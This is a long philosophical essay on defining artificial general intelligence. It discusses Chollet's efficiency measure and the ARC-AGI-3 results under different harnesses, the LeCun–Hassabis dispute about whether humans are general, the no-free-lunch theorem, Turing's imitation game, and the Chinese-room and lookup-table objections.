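| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.11 |
| Built-in strategy | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

All three programs would do equally well in a tournament, but the quick learner scores about eight times as high on intelligence as the slow one. The third program scores lowest because it had almost nothing left to work out.

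This is the right way to rank the programs if we want to know how they would cope with a different card game tomorrow, but it may not capture everything we mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An experienced judge may learn new things more slowly than her students do, yet few people would conclude that she is less intelligent.

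Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for designing tests, not as the one true definition. His full formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. It also still depends on a task list, as Chollet acknowledges, because somebody has to choose the scope and the value of each task. He recommends measuring machines against human abilities on tasks that matter to humans, and considers absolute universal intelligence an unsound goal.

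### Games without instructions

Chollet designed a test called ARC to go with the definition. In the 2019 version, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or general knowledge, and each has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

AI companies could still generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the latest version, says this probably happened, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the numbers that ARC assigns to colours, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This is a serious problem for any test based on Chollet's definition, because a high score may show skill rather than intelligence if the examiner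 doesn't know how much relevant experience a system has had.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The designers based the games only on ideas that people seem to have from a very early age, for example that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They excluded letters, numbers and familiar symbols.

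In terms of Chollet's formula, the designers try to control priors and difficulty, then measure experience by counting actions. If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level and an AI needs 20, the ratio is one half, which is squared to give the AI 25 per cent for the level. If the AI needs 100 actions, it gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, an AI that matched the human standard on the first four levels and failed the last would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15, or about 67 per cent. An AI that is faster than people can earn up to 115 per cent on a level, according to *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, but the score for each game is capped at 100 per cent.

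*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the test's score ignores how long a system reasons and how much computing it does between moves. The test therefore measures how much a system has to try out in the game, but not how much time or computing it needs to learn from what it tries.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that for each game, at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level. A typical person may not be able to complete them all. The number of actions to beat on each level is roughly the median among people who finished it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

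### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, runs the test. When the test came out, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5 per cent. Six months later, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent under one set of conditions and 99.9 per cent under another.

The conditions differ in the harness, the software that shows the model each frame of the game and passes on its moves. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter used OpenAI's own features to preserve Astra's private reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations to fit its context window. ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort.

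| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also corrects TNW's own comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness.

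TNW's headline goes too far, though. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described giving Sol the same kind of help with memory. Its score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones Astra played. A similar harness left the older model far below 99.9 per cent, so much of the improvement must have come from the new model.

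Which score is fairer depends on what we want to know. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should succeed with it. But the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move, so if the aim is to compare a machine with a person, letting the machine keep its earlier reasoning seems reasonable. The adapter is also closer to how people use OpenAI's products.

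Some other harnesses are designed around particular games. In March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of one game by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers had developed using a few of the public games. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* reasonably concludes that a score achieved with such a harness partly measures the intelligence of the harness's designers. A general-purpose memory doesn't raise this worry, since it contains no hints about the games.

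By the test's measure, Astra learned more efficiently than people. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels. But the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was one. This is consistent with the foundation's treatment of low scores as evidence that AI was far from AGI, just as failing an eye test can show that someone shouldn't drive even though passing it doesn't show that they can.

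The test also covers much less than ARC Prize's own definition of AGI, a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Most of the games take people a few minutes, and all of them have fixed rules and a definite way to win. Learning to be a midwife takes years, and a midwife has to remember on Friday what she learned on Monday. A set of separate games doesn't test that kind of memory. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that matching human efficiency doesn't show that a system would adjust its reasoning correctly when the task or the evidence changed.

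### Are humans general?

ARC Prize assumes that humans are the standard of generality. Yann LeCun of New York University, a pioneer of modern neural networks, denies that human intelligence is general at all. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis posted that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" and argued that they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

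LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They say people have finite time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computer programs easily beat him.

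Chollet had already collected better evidence for this. People are remarkably good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. We can pack shapes together in two dimensions, struggle in three, and are effectively helpless in four. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which helps a person run, swim and climb but wouldn't let anyone survive on the surface of Venus.

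Hassabis's defence is too broad, because it also applies to a home computer from 1985. With unlimited time and memory, that computer could run any program, including whatever program turns out to be the best AI. If that were enough for general intelligence, we would have had AGI for decades.

LeCun's argument has the opposite fault, because it sets too strict a standard for generality. For problems with just twenty yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer, the number of ways to assign answers to the possible combinations of inputs has more than 315,000 digits. Any finite system can handle only a negligible share of these, so if generality required more, nothing could ever be general. We don't normally use the word so strictly; we call a shop a general store, for example, even though it doesn't stock everything.

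Both sides accept that people can learn a wide range of things, within limits. They disagree about how wide that range must be to count as "general", and no experiment will settle that. A more practical disagreement is whether AI developers should aim for one system with human breadth or many specialized ones.

### No free lunch

LeCun and his co-authors support their case with the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, no method of learning or searching is best for all possible problems, because all methods do equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally.

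For example, if three boxes each contain a red or a blue ball, there are eight possible arrangements. Two learners open the first two boxes and guess the colour of the third ball. One always guesses the same colour as the second ball, and the other always guesses the opposite. Any two balls they see fit exactly two arrangements, one where the third ball is red and one where it is blue, so each learner is right in four of the eight arrangements. A cleverer rule wouldn't help, because the first two balls carry no information about the third.

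So a learner can beat guesswork only if its assumptions suit the problems it meets, which means no learner can do without assumptions. But the theorem counts every chaotic arrangement as equally likely as every orderly one. As Chollet notes, the problems that matter in our universe aren't spread evenly over all possible problems. If a factory usually fills neighbouring boxes with the same colour, for example, the first learner will do better than the second. The theorem doesn't rule out one learner being better than another at everything people care about.

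LeCun and his co-authors use the theorem to reject definitions that cover everything computable, such as Legg and Hutter's, as "not feasible". The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because that measure gives simple environments more weight. LeCun and his co-authors also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each of infinitely many tasks. But Legg and Hutter's weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of environments must account for, say, 99 per cent of the total. Their measure is also a scale rather than a target, so it can be useful even if no system can reach the top, just as the Kelvin scale is useful even though nothing can be cooled to absolute zero.

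### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun and his co-authors propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", or SAI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They say a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that the best-known definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these tests. SAI should have to meet the same tests.

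**Feasible.** SAI has one advantage. The system must be able to learn any of the tasks, but it needn't be good at all of them at once, just as a gifted linguist might be able to learn any language without speaking them all. But exceeding humans at "any" task is as impossible as exceeding them at the US commissioners' "every task", because humans can already play some games, such as noughts and crosses, perfectly. SAI is also in some tension with the paper's slogan that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. If specialists always win, as the paper claims, it is hard to see why one system should be the fastest learner of everything.

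The SAI paper argues that *A Definition of AGI*, Hassabis and Chollet are inconsistent because they call human-like abilities general. SAI avoids this problem mainly because its name doesn't include the word "general". The paper also objects to using human performance as the benchmark, but we can't tell whether a machine exceeds humans without measuring how well humans do.

**Possible to assess.** They reject OpenAI's definition because the set of economically valuable tasks keeps growing, but the set of tasks humans can do grows too, and the useful tasks beyond it are open-ended. They admit that they leave "utility" for others to define, although its definition determines which tasks count. Learning speed is also an incomplete measure until someone specifies whether to count hours, examples or actions. It doesn't account for prior knowledge either, so the card-playing program with the built-in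 strategy would look like the fastest learner of the three.

SAI therefore meets these standards no better than its rivals do. It is close to Chollet's definition, as its authors say, but it doesn't allow for prior knowledge as his does, and without that allowance a comparison between two learners isn't fair.

### Able to learn, or able to do?

By ARC Prize's definition, a machine that could learn any skill as efficiently as a person would be an AGI even before it had learned to do something as simple as answering a telephone. The definition would exclude a machine that needed a thousand times as much practice as a person, even if its makers had already given it enough practice to do every existing job.

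The second machine matters more to someone worried about unemployment next year, but the first matters more to someone who wants to know what will happen when the work changes. Each time it changes, the second machine's makers would have to collect many new examples. If they could do that cheaply and quickly, the difference would hardly matter to an employer.

Learning works better as part of a capability-based definition than as a replacement for one. We already judge people this way. A hospital expects a newly qualified nurse to do some things on her first day and to learn others within a few months, at a reasonable cost and without harming anyone. A definition of AGI could likewise specify which tasks a machine must be able to do from the start and how much time and training it may have to learn the rest.

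## What is the reply that AGI is about capabilities and not inner nature?

Defining AGI by learning still defines it by what a machine can do, because an examiner can watch a machine learn a job as well as do one. Critics who want to know what intelligence is will find this no more satisfying than a list of tasks. The usual reply is that a definition of AGI doesn't have to explain what intelligence is. Whether that reply is fair depends on what the critics are asking for.

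### What a question of essence asks

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke distinguished two senses of the essence of gold. Its nominal essence is the set of features by which we sort things as gold, such as being yellow, heavy and easy to hammer. Its real essence is the hidden makeup that explains those features. Locke thought people had to sort things by nominal essences because they didn't know the real ones. Chemists have since found the real essence of gold, which is that its atoms have 79 protons, so they can say that iron pyrites, or "fool's gold", isn't gold, however much it looks like it.

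In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a substance's hidden makeup determines whether a word like "water" applies to it, even when nobody knows what that makeup is. Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has a different chemical formula. He thought this liquid wouldn't be water. A sailor who landed there in 1750 and called it water would have been wrong, although no test he knew of could have shown the mistake.

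A capability-based definition of AGI is like a nominal essence, since it lists the signs we would recognise AGI by. The equivalent of H₂O for intelligence would be a hidden feature that all intelligent things share and that explains why they can learn and solve problems. If we knew what that feature was, we might find that a machine with all the abilities in the definition didn't have it.

Nobody has found such a feature, though it is easy to think we have. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, warns that people infer an inner capacity from behaviour, call both "intelligence", and then use the capacity to explain the behaviour. He compares this to the doctor in Molière who says a sleeping potion works because of its "dormitive principle". Describing water as H₂O is a much better explanation because it lets us predict, for example, that an electric current will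 split water into two volumes of hydrogen for every one of oxygen. A real essence of intelligence would similarly have to let us predict something, such as which machines will fail at which unfamiliar tasks.

Intelligence may have no single underlying feature to find. Jade turned out to be two minerals that look alike, jadeite and nephrite. Weeds have no hidden nature in common, because a weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it. If intelligence is like jade, humans and machines might have different kinds of it, and if it is like weeds, searching for its essence is a mistake.

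Bruiger proposes that intelligence is ultimately the ability of a living thing to keep itself alive. On this view, all living things are intelligent, and a machine that isn't an artificial organism only displays the intelligence of its makers. A program that outperformed every doctor in the world might therefore not count as intelligent, even though a bacterium would. Biologists might sensibly use the word this way, but the definition wouldn't help a hospital plan its staffing.

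### Turing's game

The reply that we can leave such questions aside goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" and declined to define "think". He said that if the word's meaning depended on common usage, we would have to answer the question with an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game.

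In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. If men fool the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, the machine has to do about as well. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part, and in the version people use today the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

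The players type their answers so that their bodies don't affect the result. Turing didn't want to penalise a machine for being unable to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He also wanted to admit machines whose engineers couldn't satisfactorily describe how the machines worked. That was far-sighted, because the people who build large language models are in roughly that position.

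Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Machines took longer than that, but they have now done much better. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, mentions a March 2025 test in which people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time. They were choosing between the model and a real person, so they were right only 27 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

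Turing called this game a criterion for thinking. People often say he meant it as a definition, but Jack Copeland, who wrote the introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, shows that he didn't. Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike a person's that it would lose. On Copeland's reading, success is arguably enough to show that something thinks, but something that fails may still think.

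The game is also an awkward test of AGI, because a machine has to hide whatever it does better than people. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, when the correct answer is 105,721. A machine that gave the right total instantly would reveal that it wasn't human.

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he wrote that we can't abandon it altogether, because people will disagree about whether his question about the imitation game is a proper substitute.

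### "Would be called intelligent"

The reply also comes from the proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) based the project on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it.

This is a claim about intelligence itself, and the organisers were interested in what went on inside their machines. Marvin Minsky hoped to build a machine that would form a model of its surroundings and try out solutions in the model before acting. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM wanted a machine to show originality. He thought researchers could either find out how the brain produces originality or write programs to solve a class of problems that require it. He had mostly been trying the first approach.

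The sentence people usually quote is more cautious. It takes the problem, "for the present purpose", to be making a machine behave "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were ...". It comes from a mailing list attached to the proposal, though writers often date it to 1955. The list includes people who had already attended the summer project, so McCarthy must have drawn it up later. The encyclopedia entry *Dartmouth workshop* gives the year as 1956.

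On its own, the sentence is too easy to satisfy, because a pocket calculator does sums at a speed that would make a person seem brilliant. A definition of AGI based on it must also require the machine to do many different things that would seem intelligent in a person.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* complains that formulas like McCarthy's "duck the question" of whether behaviour that shows intelligence in a person also shows it in a machine. They do, but McCarthy was only explaining who should be on a mailing list, so he could reasonably leave the question to others.

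### Can submarines swim?

Some people think the question isn't worth answering. Dijkstra (1984) said in *The threats to computing science* that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim. This is a fact about English, and it makes no difference to how submarines are built or how fast they go.

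People now often cite the remark to defend judging machines by what they can do, but Edsger Dijkstra had no sympathy with the ambition to build machines that match people at everything. He was complaining that Turing and John von Neumann had confused computer scientists about their subject. Later in the same talk he attacked the "dogma" that machines can do whatever we can, only better and more cheaply. He wanted his colleagues to work on keeping programs simple.

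Bruiger thinks that using one word for what people and machines do can hide important differences. His example is baseball, where a pitcher and a pitching machine both "pitch". The machine is fine for practising a swing, but a batter who trained only against machines wouldn't learn to read a pitcher's arm or guess what an opponent will try next. This difference matters, but the batter can see it by watching, without knowing the essence of pitching. It is therefore a reason to describe the machine's abilities in more detail.

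### The argument step by step

None of these writers was defending a definition of AGI, but their remarks suggest an argument for one:

1. The effects of AI on work, science and safety follow from what AI systems do.
2. People can observe and test what systems can do.
3. People disagree about the inner nature of intelligence, even in humans.
4. So a definition of AGI made for predicting or managing these effects should use capabilities.

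The argument is modest, because its conclusion covers only definitions made for certain purposes. The first premise is plainly true of work, since a machine that can run a mine affects the miners the same way whatever it is like inside. Safety is less simple, because what a system can do is different from what it will do. Two machines might both be able to design a dangerous virus, but one might always refuse while the other helps anyone who asks. A regulator could use a capability-based definition to decide that both machines need watching, but not to tell which is more dangerous.

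The second premise is true if the tester is careful. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games show how much can depend on the software around a model. A machine that fails might have succeeded under better conditions, so it is easier to show that a machine can do something than that it can't.

The third premise, that people disagree about inner nature, isn't enough to rule out a definition based on it. If it were, it would also rule out capability-based definitions, since people disagree about which capabilities AGI requires. A better argument for defining AGI by capabilities is that people can settle which ones to require by making a choice. An official can decide which tasks matter for her purpose, write them down and run the tests, but she can't discover the inner nature of intelligence that way.

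If we accept all this, we have good reason to judge systems by what they can do, as Morris and colleagues do. But the argument doesn't show that "everything a human can do" is the right set of capabilities. Someone worried about engineered diseases needs to know how good a machine is at biology, and can ignore whether it writes good poetry.

### The *Nature* article

Chen and colleagues make a more ambitious argument in their *Nature* article announcing that AGI had arrived. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. As Johnson explains, they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each. They don't require a machine to be perfect, master every field, work like a brain or outperform people.

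They argue that we should judge machines as we judge each other. We infer other people's understanding from how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and become more confident as the evidence builds up. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. A doctor makes one when she concludes that a patient with a fever, a cough and a particular rash has measles, because nothing else would explain the symptoms so well.

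The article sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his colleagues say the leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that few humans reach the third.

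They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. That is true, but a machine's abilities may not come in the combinations we are used to seeing in people, so it isn't necessarily unfair to require more evidence for a machine.

Much of the article consists of answers to objections. These are some of them:

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| Language models need far more examples than a child does | A chess master who needed ten years is as good as one who needed one |
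| They make things up | People have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently |
| They have no model of the world | Having one only requires being able to say what would happen if things were different |
| They have no bodies | We would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's disability didn't make him less intelligent |
| They don't set their own goals | The Oracle of Delphi could be intelligent even if it only answered when asked |

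The two chess masters are equally good at chess, but the one who learned in a year would probably also learn bridge faster, and for Chollet that difference is what matters. On made-up facts, a commenter on Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can usually say where her knowledge ends, whereas it is hard to predict where a language model will make mistakes. A person who knows when to say "I'm not sure" is a much safer source of advice than one who doesn't, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

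In the same discussion, the philosopher Daniel Story raised a deeper problem with the answer about bodies. Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, and some of those tasks involve moving around and handling things. Yet they attribute critics' mention of such tasks to "an anthropocentric bias". It is hard to call critics biased for including these tasks when the definition itself uses humans as the standard. Chen and his colleagues could avoid the problem by excluding physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do. But that would be a choice about which tasks to count, and critics could choose differently without being biased.

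### More than the modest argument needs

Chen and his colleagues conclude that machines really have general intelligence. The modest argument doesn't depend on that conclusion. Someone could accept all four of its steps and still agree with the philosopher Edward Feser, who wrote a reply to the article, that the machines don't have general intelligence.

They also go further by separating, as Johnson describes it, what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have because of how they evolved. What intelligence requires is a question about essence, even if the answer is mostly a list of things it doesn't require, such as a body, independent goals and fast learning.

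Some of the features they set aside matter a great deal to AI's effects. A mining company can't leave an oracle in charge overnight if the oracle acts only when someone asks it a question. The article also treats speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not part of it. That is a reasonable account of intelligence, since a slow thinker can still be a good one, but an employer choosing between a machine and a person will care about all three. The modest argument therefore supports a different definition from theirs.

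They know that autonomy has consequences. David Danks, one of the four, told Johnson that AI systems can now have dramatic effects on the world without a human in between, and the article calls for responsible design and shared governance. But if autonomy makes governance urgent, a government should look for autonomy directly, since an announcement that machines are generally intelligent doesn't show whether they are autonomous.

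### Fruit and look-up tables

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous to the inference itself. He can usually tell at a glance whether something in a grocery shop is real fruit. But a glance would not be enough if he knew that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit and that he might be looking at some of it. He thinks the same applies to language models, because large teams of engineers built them to produce humanlike answers. To infer the best explanation, we have to use everything we know, including how the thing came about.

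Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose someone judging at a glance always recognises real fruit but also mistakes one fake in five for real. In a shop with 999 real fruits and one fake, something that looks real is real more than 99.9 per cent of the time. In a theatre's prop room with 100 real fruits and 900 fakes, all the real ones and 180 of the fakes look real. The same evidence supports a different conclusion there, because something that looks real is real only about 36 per cent of the time.

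Maudlin is right that it isn't a bias to take a machine's origins into account, but that doesn't show that the inference fails. We could test the fruit in the prop room by cutting it open or planting the seeds, and we can test a language model by giving it problems unlike anything in its training data. If it had only memorised answers, it should do badly, so success would be evidence that it hadn't.

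Maudlin doesn't think any amount of success would be enough. He relies on an objection that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy made in 1956. A machine could in principle hold a gigantic table with a suitable reply to everything an interrogator might type, given the conversation so far. It would pass Turing's test by looking things up, and hardly anyone would say it was thinking.

Such a table couldn't physically exist. Suppose a five-minute conversation contains 1,000 characters, and that at each point only two characters could sensibly come next. That allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations, or about 10³⁰¹, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Copeland concludes that the objection would refute a definition of thinking, which has to hold in every possible world, but not Turing's criterion, which only has to work in ours.

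Maudlin thinks the size of the system is irrelevant. Once we know that a system without intelligence could give the right answers, how big it would have to be is an open question, and he thinks language models prove that it can be fairly small. But this assumes that language models aren't intelligent, which is what he is trying to show.

The objection barely weakens the modest argument. A wax apple looks like an apple but can't feed anyone, whereas a machine that translates a contract accurately gives the client a translated contract to sign, even if it looked up every sentence in a table. Someone interested only in the effects on translators could count the table as an AGI, provided it could also do everything else a human can.

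### From "general intelligence" to "AGI"

The philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks Chen and his colleagues asked the wrong question. In *Turing cycles*, he points out that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many people use "AGI" interchangeably with "superintelligence", even though the term seems to add only "artificial" to "general intelligence". Magnus says it brings to mind characters like C-3PO from *Star Wars* and Commander Data from *Star Trek*. Chen and his colleagues do distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence, but someone who reads that AGI has arrived may still expect far more than a program with a wide range of skills.

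Magnus blames marketing for the term "AGI", saying people needed it only because companies had begun to call all sorts of machine learning "AI". His history is doubtful, because researchers were already calling narrow programs AI when Goertzel adopted "AGI". But the point about associations doesn't depend on where the term came from. If Chen and his colleagues had announced only that language models have broad, expert-level abilities, many critics would have agreed.

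Magnus also doubts that human-level intelligence is one thing, calling it a "grab bag of abilities". He answers the question in the article's title with yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and his colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the opposite view as too remote from most discussion of AI. The modest argument doesn't need this assumption, so it is compatible with both Magnus's view and Gopnik's view that general intelligence doesn't exist.

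### Where the modest argument succeeds

The argument is strong enough for most practical decisions, because they don't require a theory of intelligence. A labour ministry that wants to know which jobs are at risk needs to find out what machines can do, how reliably and at what cost. A chemist can test a drug that a machine designed without asking whether the machine understood any chemistry. Two companies could write a contract that depends on AGI, as long as they agreed on the tests for it.

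The reply works less well for safety. Tests can show whether a machine is able to break into a bank's computers, and a regulator should want to know that whatever the machine is like inside. But she also needs to know how it will behave in situations that nobody has tested, and to judge that she will want to know how the machine works as well as how it has performed so far. Leon Bergen, another of the four authors, told Johnson that we lack a detailed account of how language models' abilities emerged, and that this gap becomes more important as the models become more capable.

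A definition of AGI by capability leaves out how machines think, which is what a psychologist studies when she asks whether machines and people think in similar ways. It also leaves out whether a machine can suffer. An official could have perfect results for a machine on every task a human can do and still not know whether switching it off would harm it.

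## Does the question of essence come back?

Some philosophers argue that a machine could do everything a human can and still not be intelligent. If they are right, no list of tasks can define intelligence. People who define AGI by capability can mostly accept that. A harder problem for them is that we may need to know something about how a machine works just to say what it can do.

### The Chinese room

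The best-known argument of this kind concerns a man who answers questions in a language he doesn't know. Searle (1980) made it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, in response to claims about a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some people concluded that it understood the story.

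Searle's argument against this goes as follows:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers.
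5. He gets so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
6. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
7. A computer running the program does nothing that he doesn't do, so running a program isn't enough for understanding.

The most famous answer, the "systems reply", is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Similarly, no single brain cell understands English. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system can't understand it either, because it is part of him.

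That last step is weak, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a heavy suitcase contains a light jacket. Searle's better point is that the man knows the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but knows only which Chinese symbols follow which others. Supporters of the systems reply can still say that this describes the man's knowledge and not the system's.

A capability-based definition of AGI doesn't depend on whether this argument succeeds, because the room's performance is accepted in step 5. If the room could also do everything else a human can, it would be an AGI by that definition, whether or not anything in it understood Chinese. The argument is a bigger problem for Chen and colleagues, who concluded in *Nature* that machines really are generally intelligent because they perform so well.

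### A table of conversations

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, asks what it means to be intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason rather than being cleverer than somebody else. He attacks the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He chose the word "capacity" to make the definition as strong as he could, since a clever person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still has the capacity.

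He then describes a machine that has this capacity too. A large, well-funded team writes out every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. Each time the judge replies, the machine searches again for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far.

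This is a detailed version of the look-up table that Shannon and McCarthy proposed in 1956. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Yet it meets the definition, so he concludes that the definition is wrong and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He doesn't think he needs a better definition to show that this one is wrong. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without knowing what life is.

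*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

If Block is right, a machine could be an "artificial general intelligence" by the capability definition without being intelligent. Wang and Ji object in *AGI as Second Being* (2025) that purely functional definitions would count look-up tables as intelligent and turn the word into "a mere engineering label". But names are often misleading. A koala bear isn't a bear, and the name does no harm as long as nobody draws conclusions from it. The term "AGI" does harm when a company claims to have built it under a definition that concerns only performance, and lets the public assume that the machine thinks.

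### Could the table exist?

Suppose the machine only has to handle exchanges of 50 words, from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000 choices for each word, so the number of possible exchanges is 10,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Most of those exchanges are gibberish, so 10²⁰⁰ is too high for a table of sensible English. By a standard estimate, each English word carries about five bits, which makes it about as hard to predict as a choice among 32 equally likely words. That gives 32⁵⁰ exchanges, or about 10⁷⁵. The number grows very quickly with length, though, and Block's rough figure for an hour's conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

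Block isn't troubled by this, because he is attacking a definition, not a practical test. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the machine is conceivable, but asks how long a conversation would have to be to rule out any lookup table that could exist in the real universe.

He assumes that the smallest volume physics allows can hold one bit, and calculates how many such volumes fit in the largest part of the universe that could affect us. Rounding up generously, he gets 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table that covers every conversation of *n* bits needs about 2ⁿ entries, so by this estimate the table no longer fits once conversations reach about 670 bits, or roughly 140 words, which people can say in under a minute.

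The result hardly depends on the physics, because doubling the storage lets the table handle only one more bit of conversation. Shieber calculates that even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would fail after about 800 words, or less than five minutes of conversation. His blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) describes a later calculation that also accounts for limits on communication and reduces the time to a few seconds.

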